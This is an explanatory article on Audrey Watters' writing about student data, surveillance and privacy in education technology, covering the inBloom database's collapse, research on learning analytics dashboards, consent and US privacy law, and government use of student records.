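# Audrey Watters on student data, surveillance and privacy in education technology

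## Audrey Watters and the inBloom student database

Audrey Watters is an American writer on education technology, or ed-tech, which covers the software, devices and services that schools and universities buy or use, and the industry that makes them. She is best known for Hack Education, a blog she ran from spring 2010 to spring 2022, and for the long annual reviews of the industry she published there. "Data vs Privacy" was one of the ten subjects in the fourth review, *Top Ed-Tech Trends of 2013*. Since the early 2010s she has argued that schools and their suppliers collect too much data about students, that students cannot meaningfully consent to this, and that the result is surveillance presented as help.

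Watters trained in folklore, but she had also worked in ed-tech. Her online career record lists two years at the International Society for Technology in Education and a seat, from 2012 to 2014, on the advisory board of SXSWedu, the conference where inBloom later launched. Her book *Teaching Machines* (2021) is a history of the mechanical teaching devices that the psychologists Sidney Pressey and B. F. Skinner tried to bring to market in the 1920s and 1950s. Her site calls her "ed-tech's Cassandra", after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. In 2023 she began a newsletter, Second Breakfast, to write about health technology, but she soon turned it back to ed-tech because she could not ignore the stories about artificial intelligence "revolutionizing" education. She was still publishing there in November 2026.

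### What schools record and what vendors hold

A school keeps its official records, such as enrollment, grades, attendance and discipline, in a database called a student information system. The companies and non-profits that supply the school's software, known as vendors, usually hold some of the school's data too. They also collect "data exhaust", which is data generated as a by-product of using a program, such as search queries, location, time spent on a page and keystroke patterns.

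Two federal laws cover parts of this. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), parents can inspect a child's education records and ask for corrections, and a school generally needs their written consent to release the records of a student under 18, as The Hechinger Report explained in March 2013. But the exceptions are wide. Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan (2017) note in *The Legacy of inBloom*, a Data & Society case study, that amendments to FERPA had stretched the term "school officials" to include vendors and contractors. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) restricts the online collection of data from children under 13, and since 2013 it has covered persistent identifiers, the codes by which a website recognizes the same user over time. In 2013, neither law fitted a fifteen-year-old's search queries well, because the student was too old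 for COPPA and few people thought of a search query as an education record.

### How inBloom worked

The programs that a school used could not easily exchange data. Herold (2014), in *InBloom’s Collapse Shines Spotlight on Data-Sharing Challenges*, reported that staff downloaded student information from each system by hand, arranged it in spreadsheets and uploaded it to the vendor. The process could take weeks, was not secure and had to be repeated for each vendor. According to inBloom's chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, teachers in one Massachusetts district had to log in to 20 separate places that stored test results.

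The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation put $100 million into a common solution, which began in 2011 as the Shared Learning Collaborative and became a non-profit named inBloom in February 2013. Nine states with more than 11 million students between them took part at the start: Colorado, Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, Kentucky, Louisiana, Massachusetts, New York and North Carolina. Wireless Generation, an ed-tech company that Rupert Murdoch's News Corp had bought in 2010, built much of the system.

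inBloom would hold each district's data in one standard format on Amazon's servers. A software developer could then write a single connection to inBloom, instead of a different one for every district, and the same math game would work in several states. What each person could see depended on a role. A teacher saw the students in her own classes and could update their assignments and assessments. A principal saw every student in the school but could not change those entries. An administrator for the district or state decided which outside applications could connect, and which information each of them could reach.

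The inBloom database had more than 400optional fields for school administrators to fill in, according to a *New York Times* report that Watters later quoted in Hack Education (2019). That piece lists the decade's hundred worst ed-tech debacles, and she ranked inBloom fourteenth. Some of the fields were intimate, such as whether an adult at home was the "father's significant other" or whether a child had left school as the victim of a serious violent incident. Schools, not families, decided whether to fill them in.

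### Watters' article of February 2013

Watters wrote about the project for Hack Education the week it changed its name. She began with the wasted effort in schools, where staff typed the same rosters and grades into one program after another and struggled to build a full profile of a student or follow her progress. She then covered the objections, mainly those of Leonie Haimson, who runs the New York City group Class Size Matters. Haimson told her that the states had gone ahead without parental consent and would also open students' records to vendors without it. To Haimson, the talk of "open" source and "open" access meant opening for business. She also pointed to inBloom's policy, in which the organization said it could not guarantee the security of the information it stored.

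Sharren Bates, inBloom's chief product officer, replied that privacy and security were its "number one concern", that the system complied with FERPA and that encryption protected the data. Watters added that no system is completely secure and that schools were already quite vulnerable to breaches, whether they stored their data locally or in the cloud. This weakens Haimson's point about security. But Bates' answer doesn't address the complaint about consent, because a school can comply with FERPA without any parent's agreement.

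Watters then turned to vendors in general. Websites, games, textbook publishers and search engines already had a lot of student data, she wrote, including the data exhaust that nobody had traditionally counted as part of an education record. Many companies hoarded it, hoping it would be "the new oil". Her next sentence is unusual for her: "To unlock the full potential of learning analytics, we must unlock the data." (Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about students to predict or influence how they do.) She may be paraphrasing inBloom's case, since a passage on inBloom's mission follows directly, or she may be giving her own opinion. If the opinion is hers, then in early 2013 she objected more to the hoarding of student data than to the analysis of it.

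Watters was sure that people could and would use this infrastructure to monitor students, and through them teachers and schools. She described giving up control of personal data to take part in digital life as "a matter of both consent and coercion", and observed that adults were now making this bargain on behalf of children. She asked for transparency about who controls education data and for what purpose, whether a student or parent could see and amend all of it rather than only the official record, and whether the student could control it herself. She thought inBloom might resolve some of these questions and make others worse, and she left open whether its promise to release its code as open source would help students or only help vendors sell to schools.

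Watters did not simply oppose inBloom, and she never called for the project to stop, though she later argued that schools should not collect much of this data at all. In April 2013 she sent inBloom questions about what data it would gather, how long it would keep it and how parents could opt out, and she published the answers. A spokesperson said that inBloom was not creating a national database, that it discouraged the use of Social Security numbers as student IDs, and that no third party would get data unless a district or state authorized it. EdSurge's editors called the answers thoughtful in a short notice, *inBloom Controversy Continues* (2013). Four years later, Bulger and colleagues thought that the answers cleared up some misconceptions but showed that inBloom was still developing its policies. Watters remembered "hand-waving and hype".

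### The defense of inBloom

inBloom's defenders thought that most of the criticism rested on mistakes. Fisher (2013), in *Clarifying the inBloom debate*, wrote for the Christensen Institute, a think tank whose executive director sat on inBloom's board, as she disclosed. inBloom hosted data, she argued, and did not collect it. It had no legal right to sell it. Under FERPA a state or district could already pass records to a third party without parental consent if it had a legitimate educational purpose, and inBloom had no say in that decision. Meanwhile the data sat in costly, clumsy systems, or in paper files, which were not obviously any safer. A shared platform would be cheaper than fifty separate ones, would let teachers adapt lessons to each student, and might let parents compare schools on how much their students had progressed.

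Writing for the Center for Data Innovation at about the end of 2013, Castro made a blunter case in *Parents and Educators Should Embrace, Not Fear, Student Data*. He attributed most of the objections to "ignorance about the law or technology". He argued that the security disclaimer that had alarmed Haimson was standard legal language, and he found nearly the same sentence in the policy of the file-storage service Dropbox. He also pointed out that anyone could inspect inBloom's code. When Colorado's education commissioner announced the end of the state's partnership, he acknowledged that working with inBloom had alerted him to possible weaknesses in Colorado's own data storage.

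Fisher and Castro seem to have the stronger argument on the sale of data and on the disclaimer. They concede that officials can share a child's records without asking the parents, but argue that this doesn't matter because officials could do so before inBloom existed. That offers little reassurance to a parent who has just found this out. Castro advised parents to take the matter up with their elected officials.

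### How the states left

Parents in several states were already doing so. Louisiana was the first to withdraw, in April 2013, after protests and conflicting reports about whether districts were sending Social Security numbers through inBloom. *Louisiana Ends Data-Storage Arrangement with inBloom* (Ujifusa, 2013) reports that the state's superintendent, John White, withdrew its data not long after expressing support for the project. By the end of May, Georgia, Kentucky and Delaware had said they would not take part. North Carolina's only pilot district dropped out in August. In November, voters in Jefferson County, Colorado, one of the most enthusiastic pilots, elected a school board majority opposed to inBloom, and the district left too.

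Not every departure was over privacy. Education Week (2014) reported that Chicago's school system declined for strictly practical reasons. Both of inBloom's funders helped pay for Education Week's coverage.

New York was the last large partner and the most committed, because the state had built projects under Race to the Top, a federal grant program, around inBloom. About 40 districts asked to leave, even if it meant losing their federal money. Fifty Democrats in the state Assembly asked the education commissioner to withhold the data. A group of parents sued and lost in February 2014, but a month later the legislature passed a budget that barred the state from sharing identifiable student data with services like inBloom. On April 21 Streichenberger announced that inBloom would wind down. He wrote that building public acceptance would take more time and resources than anyone could have anticipated.

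### Whether stopping inBloom protected anyone

Bill Fitzgerald, who wrote about student data on the site FunnyMonkey, agreed with neither camp. He cared about student privacy and thought the campaign had picked too small a target. In FunnyMonkey's *Student Privacy, Data Collection, inBloom, and Having an Informed Conversation*, he wrote that every district in the country already had a student information system, and that security in many districts meant one overworked administrator and a superintendent whose password was his dog's name. More than 3,200 districts used a data-sharing standard that had existed since the 1990s, and few parents had heard of it.

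He argued this further in FunnyMonkey's *EdWeek and Omissions, Or Hacking Our Way Around Acknowledging Student Rights*. Federal rules required districts to collect and report data, so a district that gave up inBloom would have to buy a rival product with nearly identical privacy problems. Stopping New York from using inBloom therefore gave students no new rights and left them "just as exposed" to the next system. Using a phrase he credited to Watters, he wrote that ignoring students' right to own their data treats students as objects.

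Later events mostly support his view. When inBloom closed, the vendor eScholar was already gathering data into central warehouses for more than 3,600 districts, and about 4,500 used Pearson's PowerSchool. Clever, a start-up that passed class rosters between schools and software companies, connected 20,000 schools, though its chief executive said that it stored none of the data and was "literally nothing like inBloom". Douglas Levin, who led an association of state ed-tech directors, told Herold that the parents' victory would, ironically, probably give more control to private, for-profit companies. Three years later, Bulger and colleagues found that the market had moved toward closed, proprietary systems, which are harder for outsiders to inspect than inBloom's public code.

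Haimson told Herold that she had not known the scope of the problem before inBloom appeared, and that she planned to continue. She saw inBloom as the first fight in a longer campaign, and on that view it matters less that its rivals survived.

### The Data & Society study

Bulger and colleagues tried to explain why a project with so much money and political support failed within about a year of its launch. Between October 2015 and December 2016, they interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, finding many of them through suggestions from experts and earlier interviewees. Their list of interviewees is weighted toward state and district officials, people from technology companies, and former staff of inBloom and the Gates Foundation, and Haimson is the only opposition organizer named on it.

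Their main explanation is that the public had a low tolerance for risk and uncertainty, and inBloom failed to explain what good it would do. They also describe a good deal of ordinary mismanagement. Federal grant money encouraged a huge public launch when a small trial would have been wiser. inBloom expected to make changes as it went, but the state bureaucracies it had signed up could not work that way. Leadership passed from Wireless Generation to the Collaborative, then to the Gates Foundation and finally to inBloom. Companies that sold student information systems saw inBloom as a threat to their business. The timing was also bad. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and the retailer Target lost the card details of tens of millions of customers.

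Several interviewees described the opposition as irrational, and some compared it to the movement against vaccines. Watters objected in an essay she republished on Hack Education (2017). She argued that the study kept portraying parents as emotional and inBloom's supporters as scientific, when the parents had good reasons for suspicion. News Corp, whose subsidiary was building the system, was in the middle of a phone-hacking scandal in Britain. New York City had already spent $80 million on an earlier student database, ARIS, which teachers rarely used, and inBloom had hired many of ARIS's staff. The benefits were also unproven, and she quoted Data & Society's own earlier report on "personalized learning", which had found it unclear what such systems offered or whether they improved results.

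The study contains good evidence for her side. Tom Dunn, then communications director of New York's education department, recalled asking in meeting after meeting what the system did and what examples he could give to teachers and parents, without ever getting a sufficient answer. It is hard to call parents irrational for doubting inBloom when the official whose job was to promote it could not find out what it was for. However, the study describes no leak or sale of inBloom's data. Olga Garcia-Kaplan, a New York parent who worked in data science, told the researchers that she came to support the project once she understood its safeguards. She expected it to let her see school records about her children that she had never been able to see, which is close to what Watters had asked for in 2013.

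Much of the remaining disagreement is over the burden of proof. Haimson wanted evidence of better learning before data was shared on a large scale, while Monica Bulger answered that not understanding something is no reason to forbid it, and that people should check whether their fears are accurate. Both spoke to Herold (2017) for *Autopsy of inBloom Sparks Old Debates About Sharing Student Data*. The study discloses that Data & Society received money from Microsoft and had previously received some from the Gates Foundation, and that one author, Patrick McCormick, had worked for a company with a $31 million contract on New York's education data portal.

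### The state laws that followed

For a while, inBloom's critics seemed to have achieved more than its closure. Looking back on Hack Education in 2015, Watters wrote that after the closure, the people demanding better privacy protection had appeared to have the upper hand, at least in public opinion. In her 2016 review of the year, also on Hack Education, she reported that 49 states and the District of Columbia had introduced about 410 bills on student data privacy since 2013, and that 73 of them had become law. Her figures came from the Data Quality Campaign, a group that promotes the use of education data. Bulger and colleagues give inBloom much of the credit for these bills, although the Snowden and Target affairs must have helped. The industry also wrote a voluntary privacy pledge, which 323 organizations had signed by January 2017.

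The new laws varied. Connecticut required districts to notify parents electronically each time they signed a new contract, which provides some of the transparency Watters had wanted. Colorado required districts to adopt policies for contractors that misused data or lost control of it. Neither provision gives students control over their own data.

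## Learning analytics and students who cannot opt out

inBloom's closure and the laws that followed left open whether schools should collect so much data. By late 2015, in Watters' account, the ed-tech industry was again aggressively promoting data as the key to "personalization", meaning lessons that adapt to each student. Learning analytics was a large part of what it was selling.

### From a click to a risk score

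The process usually starts in the learning management system (LMS), the software that holds a course's materials, assignments, messages and marks. The LMS logs each action a student takes, such as opening a page, posting in a forum or handing in an essay late. Software adds these actions up into indicators, such as page views per week, which stand in for something harder to observe, such as engagement. It may combine the indicators with official records of grades, attendance or family income. A formula or statistical model then ranks the student against her classmates, or uses earlier students' results to estimate how likely she is to fail or drop out. An instructor or adviser sees the result as a color, star or number on a dashboard and decides whether to act.

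Roxana Marachi, a professor of education at San José State University, described how learning analytics can go wrong in an interview for The Markup's *The Big Business of Tracking and Profiling Students* (2022). When she hovered the cursor over a doctoral student's name in her LMS course roster, she saw one star out of three, which put the student in the "lowest third" of the course for engagement. Marachi knew her as consistently engaged in class and in correspondence, but the software was counting page views. The count may have been accurate, because an engaged student who downloads the readings once and then argues about them in class will have few page views. Marachi added that many platforms do not let instructors or students delete such labels.

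Even a well-chosen indicator can mislead, because the same behavior can mean different things in different students. *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics* (2026) gives two examples, a heavy workload and making corrections after feedback, which each help some learners and harm others.

School systems use risk scores too. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used data including income and race to estimate each student's probability of graduating on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with green, yellow or red beside each name, as The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) explains. In at least one district, an algorithm from the vendor PowerSchool rated students as more likely to drop out if they qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. Ryan Baker, who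 directs the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Learning Analytics, called this "indefensible". PowerSchool replied that it helped educators provide extra services to students at risk.

### "The Compulsion for Data"

Watters published "The Compulsion for Data" on Hack Education in December 2015, as part of her annual review. By "compulsion" she meant the urge to collect data, which she did not think computers had created. She wrote that profiling and tracking students "fit quite neatly into longstanding practices of the education system". Schools had always sorted children and threatened them with the permanent record. Software made the record longer and gave schools more ways to catch people out. She worried about who would suffer for it, and asked which students algorithms would classify as "at risk" and which as "a risk".

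Watters was scornful about personalization. She wrote that vendors talked as if schools had no way of knowing whether students understood a concept or came to class until dashboards arrived. She compared the products to monogrammed towels, which carry the customer's name but come in sizes and colors chosen by the manufacturer. She mainly criticized Knewton, a heavily funded company whose chief executive, Jose Ferreira, described its software as a "robot tutor in the sky" that could "semi-read your mind". She quoted the ed-tech consultant Michael Feldstein, who had accused Ferreira of selling snake oil. She called the results of decades of research on computer-assisted instruction "a mixed bag".

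Watters thought schools should still collect some data. She thought the public had a right to know how many sexual assaults happened on a campus, or how often a school suspended its Black students. These figures describe institutions, and universities and vendors disclosed far less about themselves than about their students. She also doubted the industry's favorite compromise, stripping names from the data and continuing to collect it. Researchers at MIT had needed only four pieces of information to pick out 90 percent of shoppers in a set of credit card records.

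In her 2016 review on Hack Education, Watters wrote that there was "little evidence that collecting more data improves teaching or learning". She thought monitoring presented as help might instead shame and demotivate students.

### Whether analytics improves learning

Most of the research tests only whether students do better when they or their teachers can see the results of the analysis. The best summary for dashboards is *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* by Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2023). They reviewed 38 studies, only nine of which assigned students to a dashboard at random. Where they could, they converted the results to Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 moves the average student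 from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

They found no evidence that dashboards had delivered the promised gains in achievement. Most of the randomized trials that measured final grades or exams found effects below 0.3, and several were close to zero. In one of the larger trials, with 556 students, Hellings and colleagues found an effect of 0.11 on the course grade, though the effect was 0.48 on exercise grades and 0.31 on the pass rate. The very large effects came mostly from weaker designs. One study of 40 students reported an effect of 2.17 after comparing those who had used a dashboard with those who had not, but students who choose to use a dashboard are probably keener already. Dashboards did more to increase participation in online courses, where several studies found medium to large effects.

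An average can also hide a benefit to the students who most need it. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Learning Analytics Dashboards*, a 2025 study of an online course environment, found that a dashboard improved both performance and the use of course materials, and that students with weak earlier grades gained more than others. Supporters of analytics would hope for this pattern, but the result needs to be repeated elsewhere.

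*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites an experiment by Faria and colleagues that suggested early-warning systems in schools can reduce chronic absence and course failure. It also notes that a warning doesn't need machine learning, since a simple rule about low grades can trigger one.

The longest record comes from Wisconsin, where Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) analyzed nearly a decade of data from the state's system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The system sorted students accurately by risk and may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no benefit. One likely reason is that nobody had planned what should happen after a student was labeled high risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state gave schools no guidance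 on how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did.

Juan Perdomo also told The Markup (2023) that, in a state as segregated as Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts could predict dropout as reliably as data on individual students, and would be easier to act on. Of these findings, this is the closest to Watters's argument, because it compares more personal data with less, and the extra data added little. The other studies compare analytics with no analytics.

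The research has improved less since 2016 than one might expect. García-García, Gómez-Núñez and Molla-Esparza (2026), in *Applications of learning analytics in the study of academic performance*, examined 19 systematic reviews of work in higher education and found notable flaws in the reviews' substance and methods. Teaching software has a better record than it did when Watters mocked Knewton. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. But that trial tested tools that instructors had designed for their own courses, not whether tracking students helps them learn.

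Watters' claim therefore holds up fairly well for grades and graduation, but it is too sweeping for participation, absence and course failure, where some systems seem to help.

### The argument about consent

Watters set out her case on consent in Hack Education's *Ed-Tech in a Time of Trump*, a talk she gave at the University of Richmond in February 2017. Most of the talk concerns the history of state record-keeping, but one passage lists what a student cannot opt out of: the LMS, the student information system, required digital textbooks and assignments, the billing and financial aid systems, and the tracking of cafeteria purchases, internet use, dorm access and gym visits. She did not lay the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

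- Students have to use this software in order to study.
- They often do not know how much data the school and its vendors hold about them.
- A student who refuses the software has to give up the course or leave the school. (Watters implies this more than she states it.)
- So when a student clicks "I agree", she has not freely consented.

The point about ignorance is well supported. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin wrote that they were shocked to learn, late in their junior year of high school, that the state had been scoring students like them. *The Datafied Student* (Jones, 2022) describes university students as mostly unaware of learning analytics and unable to leave the systems that supply its data. A school could inform students by disclosing what data it holds, but that would not make it any easier for them to refuse.

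University students, unlike schoolchildren, choose where to study, but this is a weak objection to Watters' argument because they are choosing a degree, and few are likely to compare universities by their LMS. A stronger objection is that schools compel plenty of things, such as exams, without pretending that students have agreed to them. Watters' argument shows that schools have to justify compulsory data collection by what it achieves, because they cannot point to consent. It does not show that such collection is always wrong. Schools can easily justify collecting data for a billing system, but counting page views is harder to justify, given the evidence on grades.

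### What US law allows now

US law requires less consent than many families assume. FERPA governs only the release of records and does not limit what a school collects. Hurkadli and Stewart (2026), in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, explain that schools can still release records without consent to "school officials" with a "legitimate educational interest", a phrase that each school defines for itself. Schools can also disclose records without consent for certain audits, emergencies and court orders. According to Clarke (2026), FERPA's rules last changed significantly in 2011.

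A vendor counts as a school official if it does work that employees would otherwise do, the school directly controls its use of the records, and it does not pass on identifiable data without consent. Andrew and Julie Liddell, lawyers who sue ed-tech companies, doubt that most vendors qualify. In First Fish Chronicles' *Three Lies About EdTech and the Law*, they describe helping parents in dozens of states request their children's data from vendors. The vendors routinely sent the parents to their schools, but when the schools asked, only one company promptly supplied the data. The Liddells have an interest in the outcome, but the vendors' responses bear directly on who controls the data.

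COPPA's main safeguard is a parent's verifiable consent. Changes that took effect in 2025 added a separate opt-in for targeted advertising and restricted how long companies may keep the data. Whether a school can consent in a parent's place is still disputed. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, wrote that a vendor could presume a school had obtained the parents' consent. Vendors now commonly say that the school's own agreement is enough, and the Liddells answer that the statute contains no such exception. In one of their cases, a vendor argued that school districts had also signed away families' right to a jury trial. The FTC's commissioners voted unanimously to oppose that reading of COPPA. The trial court rejected the company's request for private arbitration, and the company appealed.

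The legal gaps that existed in 2013 remain. COPPA does not cover teenagers, and it is unclear whether FERPA covers metadata, such as how long a student lingers on a page. Neither law comprehensively requires data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. Watters (2015) raised the question of metadata in a short post and predicted that people would claim an "educational purpose" for every click a student makes.

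States have filled some of the gaps. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act bars vendors from selling schoolchildren's data, using it for targeted advertising or building profiles for non-educational purposes, and at least 20 other states have similar laws. Minnesota has restricted the monitoring of school-issued devices since 2022, with exceptions for imminent threats and legal duties. But an early-warning score has an educational purpose, so laws like California's probably permit it. Neither COPPA nor state laws about schoolchildren protect Marachi's doctoral student, and FERPA may not cover her page views.

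### Feldstein on privacy "freakouts"

Feldstein thought that colleges worried about privacy law too much. He criticized vendors' hype, as his attack on Knewton shows, but he had seen the appeal of analytics early. In 2007, in a passage preserved in e-Literate's *Thoughts on Analytics and Privacy*, he wrote that if a college got an early warning about a student, "you can intervene and hopefully help that student get through a rough spot". Such a warning could help a lecturer with 300 students, who may not notice when one of them stops logging in.

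In February 2016, The Chronicle of Higher Education published Feldstein's *Muy Loco Parentis* under a headline about how "freakouts" over student privacy hamper innovation. Feldstein (2016) argued that colleges often take FERPA to be far more restrictive than it is. He opened with Georgia Tech, which had pioneered public wikis for its courses in the 1990s but later shut them all down because its lawyers believed that merely revealing that someone attended the university broke the law. He asked why students had no say in whether publishing their own wiki pages violated their privacy.

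Tracy Mitrano, academic dean of the University of Massachusetts' cybersecurity certificate programs, replied that "Vendor motivations for profit hardly qualify as freedom for a student." Watters quoted both of them in her 2016 review and added that a vendor's profit seemed to count as "innovation" these days. Mitrano had earlier proposed that colleges use every contract to require the vendor to follow the same privacy rules as the college (Farmer, 2011, *A "Bold Idea" Essential for Student Privacy*).

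Feldstein and Mitrano were partly talking about different things. A student who posts on a public wiki knows what she is publishing, and Feldstein complained that the lawyers had overruled her. In learning analytics, a student usually cannot see the data or decide who uses it, so his question about giving students a say counts against much of the practice. Watters granted part of his point in the same review, writing that people often stoked fears of FERPA to block projects, "perhaps unnecessarily in some cases".

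### The LMS as management software

In December 2020 Watters extended the argument from students to staff. In Hack Education's *Behaviorism, Surveillance, and (School) Work*, a talk at an online teach-in, she argued that much of ed-tech descends from "enterprise" software, which large organizations buy to monitor and control their workers. Microsoft was then offering managers a score for how often employees emailed, chatted and shared documents. A learning management system could measure its users in much the same way. People in education called this learning analytics, but she thought it had more to do with productivity than with learning.

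Watters called the word "management" in "learning management system" (LMS) "a dead giveaway". That is weak evidence, since a product's name does not determine how people use it. Her account of the system's origins is better evidence. She said colleges adopted the LMS to put course materials online where the institution controlled access, rather than on the open web. Her best evidence is that the LMS logs instructors' activity as well as students'. She said administrators had used log-ins to work out which graduate students were on strike, and LMS data to track how many hours teachers were working during the pandemic. She insisted that these cases were real but did not name the institutions. In a named case from her 2016 review, faculty at Our Lady of the Lake University, in Texas, discovered that administrators had been monitoring them by adding themselves to the rosters of online courses.

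## Student records and government power

The administrators who joined those course rosters in Texas were looking at their own university's data, but Watters also asked what a government could do with records like these. She raised the question in a talk in Richmond in February 2017, less than two weeks into Donald Trump's presidency. She told the audience that she would have given much the same talk under another title, such as "A Time of Neoliberalism", and that schools should worry about student data whoever was president. *Educational technology in an age of Trump* (Carrigan, 2017) quotes an interview in which she warned more specifically that schools' profiling fed a climate of surveillance, which Trump seemed ready to exploit against undocumented immigrants, Muslims and political dissidents.

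### The argument of the Richmond talk

The talk, which Hack Education published in full, starts by listing the data that school software holds on a student, such as her name, photograph, home address and race. The software may also hold her birthplace, immigration status and first language, and the language her parents speak at home. Her eligibility for free lunches or a Pell Grant, the federal grant for poorer undergraduates, reveals her family's income. Watters acknowledged that laws had long required schools to collect much of this, but said vendors were now urging them to add biometric data and students' real-time locations.

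She then noted that US universities had suffered almost 550 data breaches since 2005, involving nearly 13 million known records. Watters pointed to WikiLeaks' part in the 2016 election and asked her listeners to imagine a political enemy publishing their email, a different threat from the theft of Social Security or credit card numbers that people usually expect. She thought the danger began before any break-in, with "amassing data in the first place". Contracts often did not say how long vendors could keep the data, and some did not stop them from selling it.

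Deleting one sensitive field would not solve this, because software can often infer a trait that a student never disclosed. Watters illustrated the point with a story from her early days as a technology journalist, when she interviewed an author, whom she did not name, about his book on big data and privacy. He had given up on privacy and wanted only transparency, which meant knowing who had his data, what they did with it and how long they kept it. Then he joked that everyone would be okay as long as Nazism did not return, since Facebook already knew who was Jewish.

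Watters found the joke deeply upsetting. She did not explain why transparency was inadequate, but the joke illustrates that people are no safer for being able to see that a hostile government has a file on them. She had demanded transparency, among other things, in 2013, but by 2017 she seems to have decided that it was not enough.

The longest part of the talk is a history of the punch card. Weavers first used punched tape and cards to control looms. Herman Hollerith, an American inventor, used cards to store facts about people. A hole's position recorded someone's race or occupation, and a machine could sort and count the cards. The 1880 US census had taken almost a decade to tabulate, and Hollerith's machines saved the government $5 million on the next one. His company later became part of IBM, whose German subsidiary, Dehomag, sold the technology to Hitler's government.

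Watters drew on Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust* for her account of what followed. Clerks transferred census returns to punch cards. Column 22 recorded religion, and its third hole indicated that a person was Jewish. Officials then compared the cards with community lists, land registers and medical information, which helped them find people of Jewish ancestry, including those who did not practice the religion.

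Watters did not want her audience to treat this as a purely German story. The US census had counted enslaved people separately from 1790, and by 1890 it had separate categories for people classed as one-quarter or one-eighth Black. Following the scholar Simone Browne, Watters argued that such categories helped the state manage people by race. She asked whether schools' data collection also marked out some students as "undesirable". She concluded that educators had "confused surveillance for care" and said they could instead delete data, collect less of it, restrict who sees it, inform students and encourage them to resist.

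### What the history supports

Watters expected some listeners to object to the Nazi comparison. Mike Godwin, a lawyer, proposed in 1990 that the longer an online discussion continues, the more likely a comparison with Hitler becomes. People have since used "Godwin's law" to declare that whoever mentions the Nazis loses the argument. Watters thought this had damaged critical discussion, because people need to be able to recognize fascist ideas and practices when they persist, including in technology. She is right that a rule of etiquette does not refute a comparison, but hers still has to hold for the link between collecting data and misusing it.

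The German case is more mixed on that point than she allowed. The community lists and land registers support her, because people had made them for ordinary purposes and they still existed when a murderous government wanted them, but the censuses of 1933 and 1939 do not, because Hitler's government ordered them. If every school and church had destroyed its files, the state would still have had column 22. The history shows that records made for one purpose can later serve another, and that destroying them removes one way of finding someone. It cannot show how likely a government is to use school data like this. Her American examples don't show that either, since she describes how the census classified people but gives no case in which officials used the answers to track anyone down.

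Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, made a different complaint about another of Watters' talks, on technology trends, in which she admitted that her narratives were "quite US-centric". He replied that the more she concentrated on American politics, the less relevant her account became. This criticism applies only partly to the Richmond talk. A Canadian university is not subject to the Trump administration or to FERPA, but Watters' main example is German, and records anywhere can outlast the intentions of the people who collected them. How easily a government can obtain those records does vary by country.

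### "The Weaponization of Education Data"

Watters returned to the subject at the end of the year in *The Weaponization of Education Data* (2017), part of her annual review. Thieves had stolen 77 million user accounts from Edmodo, a social network for classrooms. That was almost six times the number of university records in the twelve-year figure she had given in February. A configuration error at another company, Schoolzilla, exposed the data of about 1.3 million students. Hackers calling themselves the Dark Overlord held several districts' data for ransom and in one case texted parents threats to kill their children. Douglas Levin, who had commented on inBloom's collapse, had counted about 280 security incidents at US public schools since January 2016.

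Watters argued that much more than privacy was now at stake. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents had arrested parents in Los Angeles as they dropped their children off at school. After a raid near Las Cruces, New Mexico, more than 2,000 students in the district stayed home. According to Watters, Washington University in St. Louis threatened to report international students to ICE if they unionized.

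No immigration agent used a school's data in these cases, as Watters describes them. The Washington University case comes closest, because a university knows which of its students hold visas. She mostly connected student data to immigration enforcement by asking questions. She asked what would happen to the data of some 800,000 people who had registered with the government under DACA, a program protecting immigrants who came to the country illegally as children, and whether software could be used to infer a student's immigration status from other records. Technology companies were working with the administration on "extreme vetting" software, which would search visa holders' online activity for signs of high risk, and she compared it to learning analytics. The methods are similar, but this does not show that anyone had used school software against immigrants.

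### What the government used in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case involves the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), a database that universities could not have refused to fill. Immigration authorities use it to check that international students are attending class and meeting other requirements (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). In mid-March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security compared about 1.3 million international student records with a national crime database. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* describes the operation, based on an official's court testimony. The comparison produced about 16,000 matches, and staff discarded all but 6,400 as false. The State Department then revoked about 3,000 visas. Homeland Security terminated the SEVIS records of those students and of others whose visas had already expired.

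The crime database also includes dropped charges, missing persons and victims of crime. One student who sued had only a speeding ticket, which the student had already disclosed on the visa application. The department restored the SEVIS records on April 25, and in May a judge ordered it not to undo this. AIP reported that the terminations had not resumed by March 2026, but the State Department reported revoking 8,000 student visas during 2025.

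This supports Watters' fear that a government would search student records in bulk and act on the results with little care. It gives less support to her remedy, because universities have to report to SEVIS. A university would have protected none of these students by deleting all the click data in its LMS.

The 74's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump’s immigration crackdown* (2026) examines search logs from Texas school districts that use Flock Safety license plate readers. The cameras upload each plate to a server, and a district can share its data with police across the country. In one month, more than 3,100 police agencies ran more than 733,000 searches that included the eight cameras of the Alvin school district, south of Houston. Thirty agencies gave an immigration-related reason for 620 of those searches, or fewer than one in a thousand.

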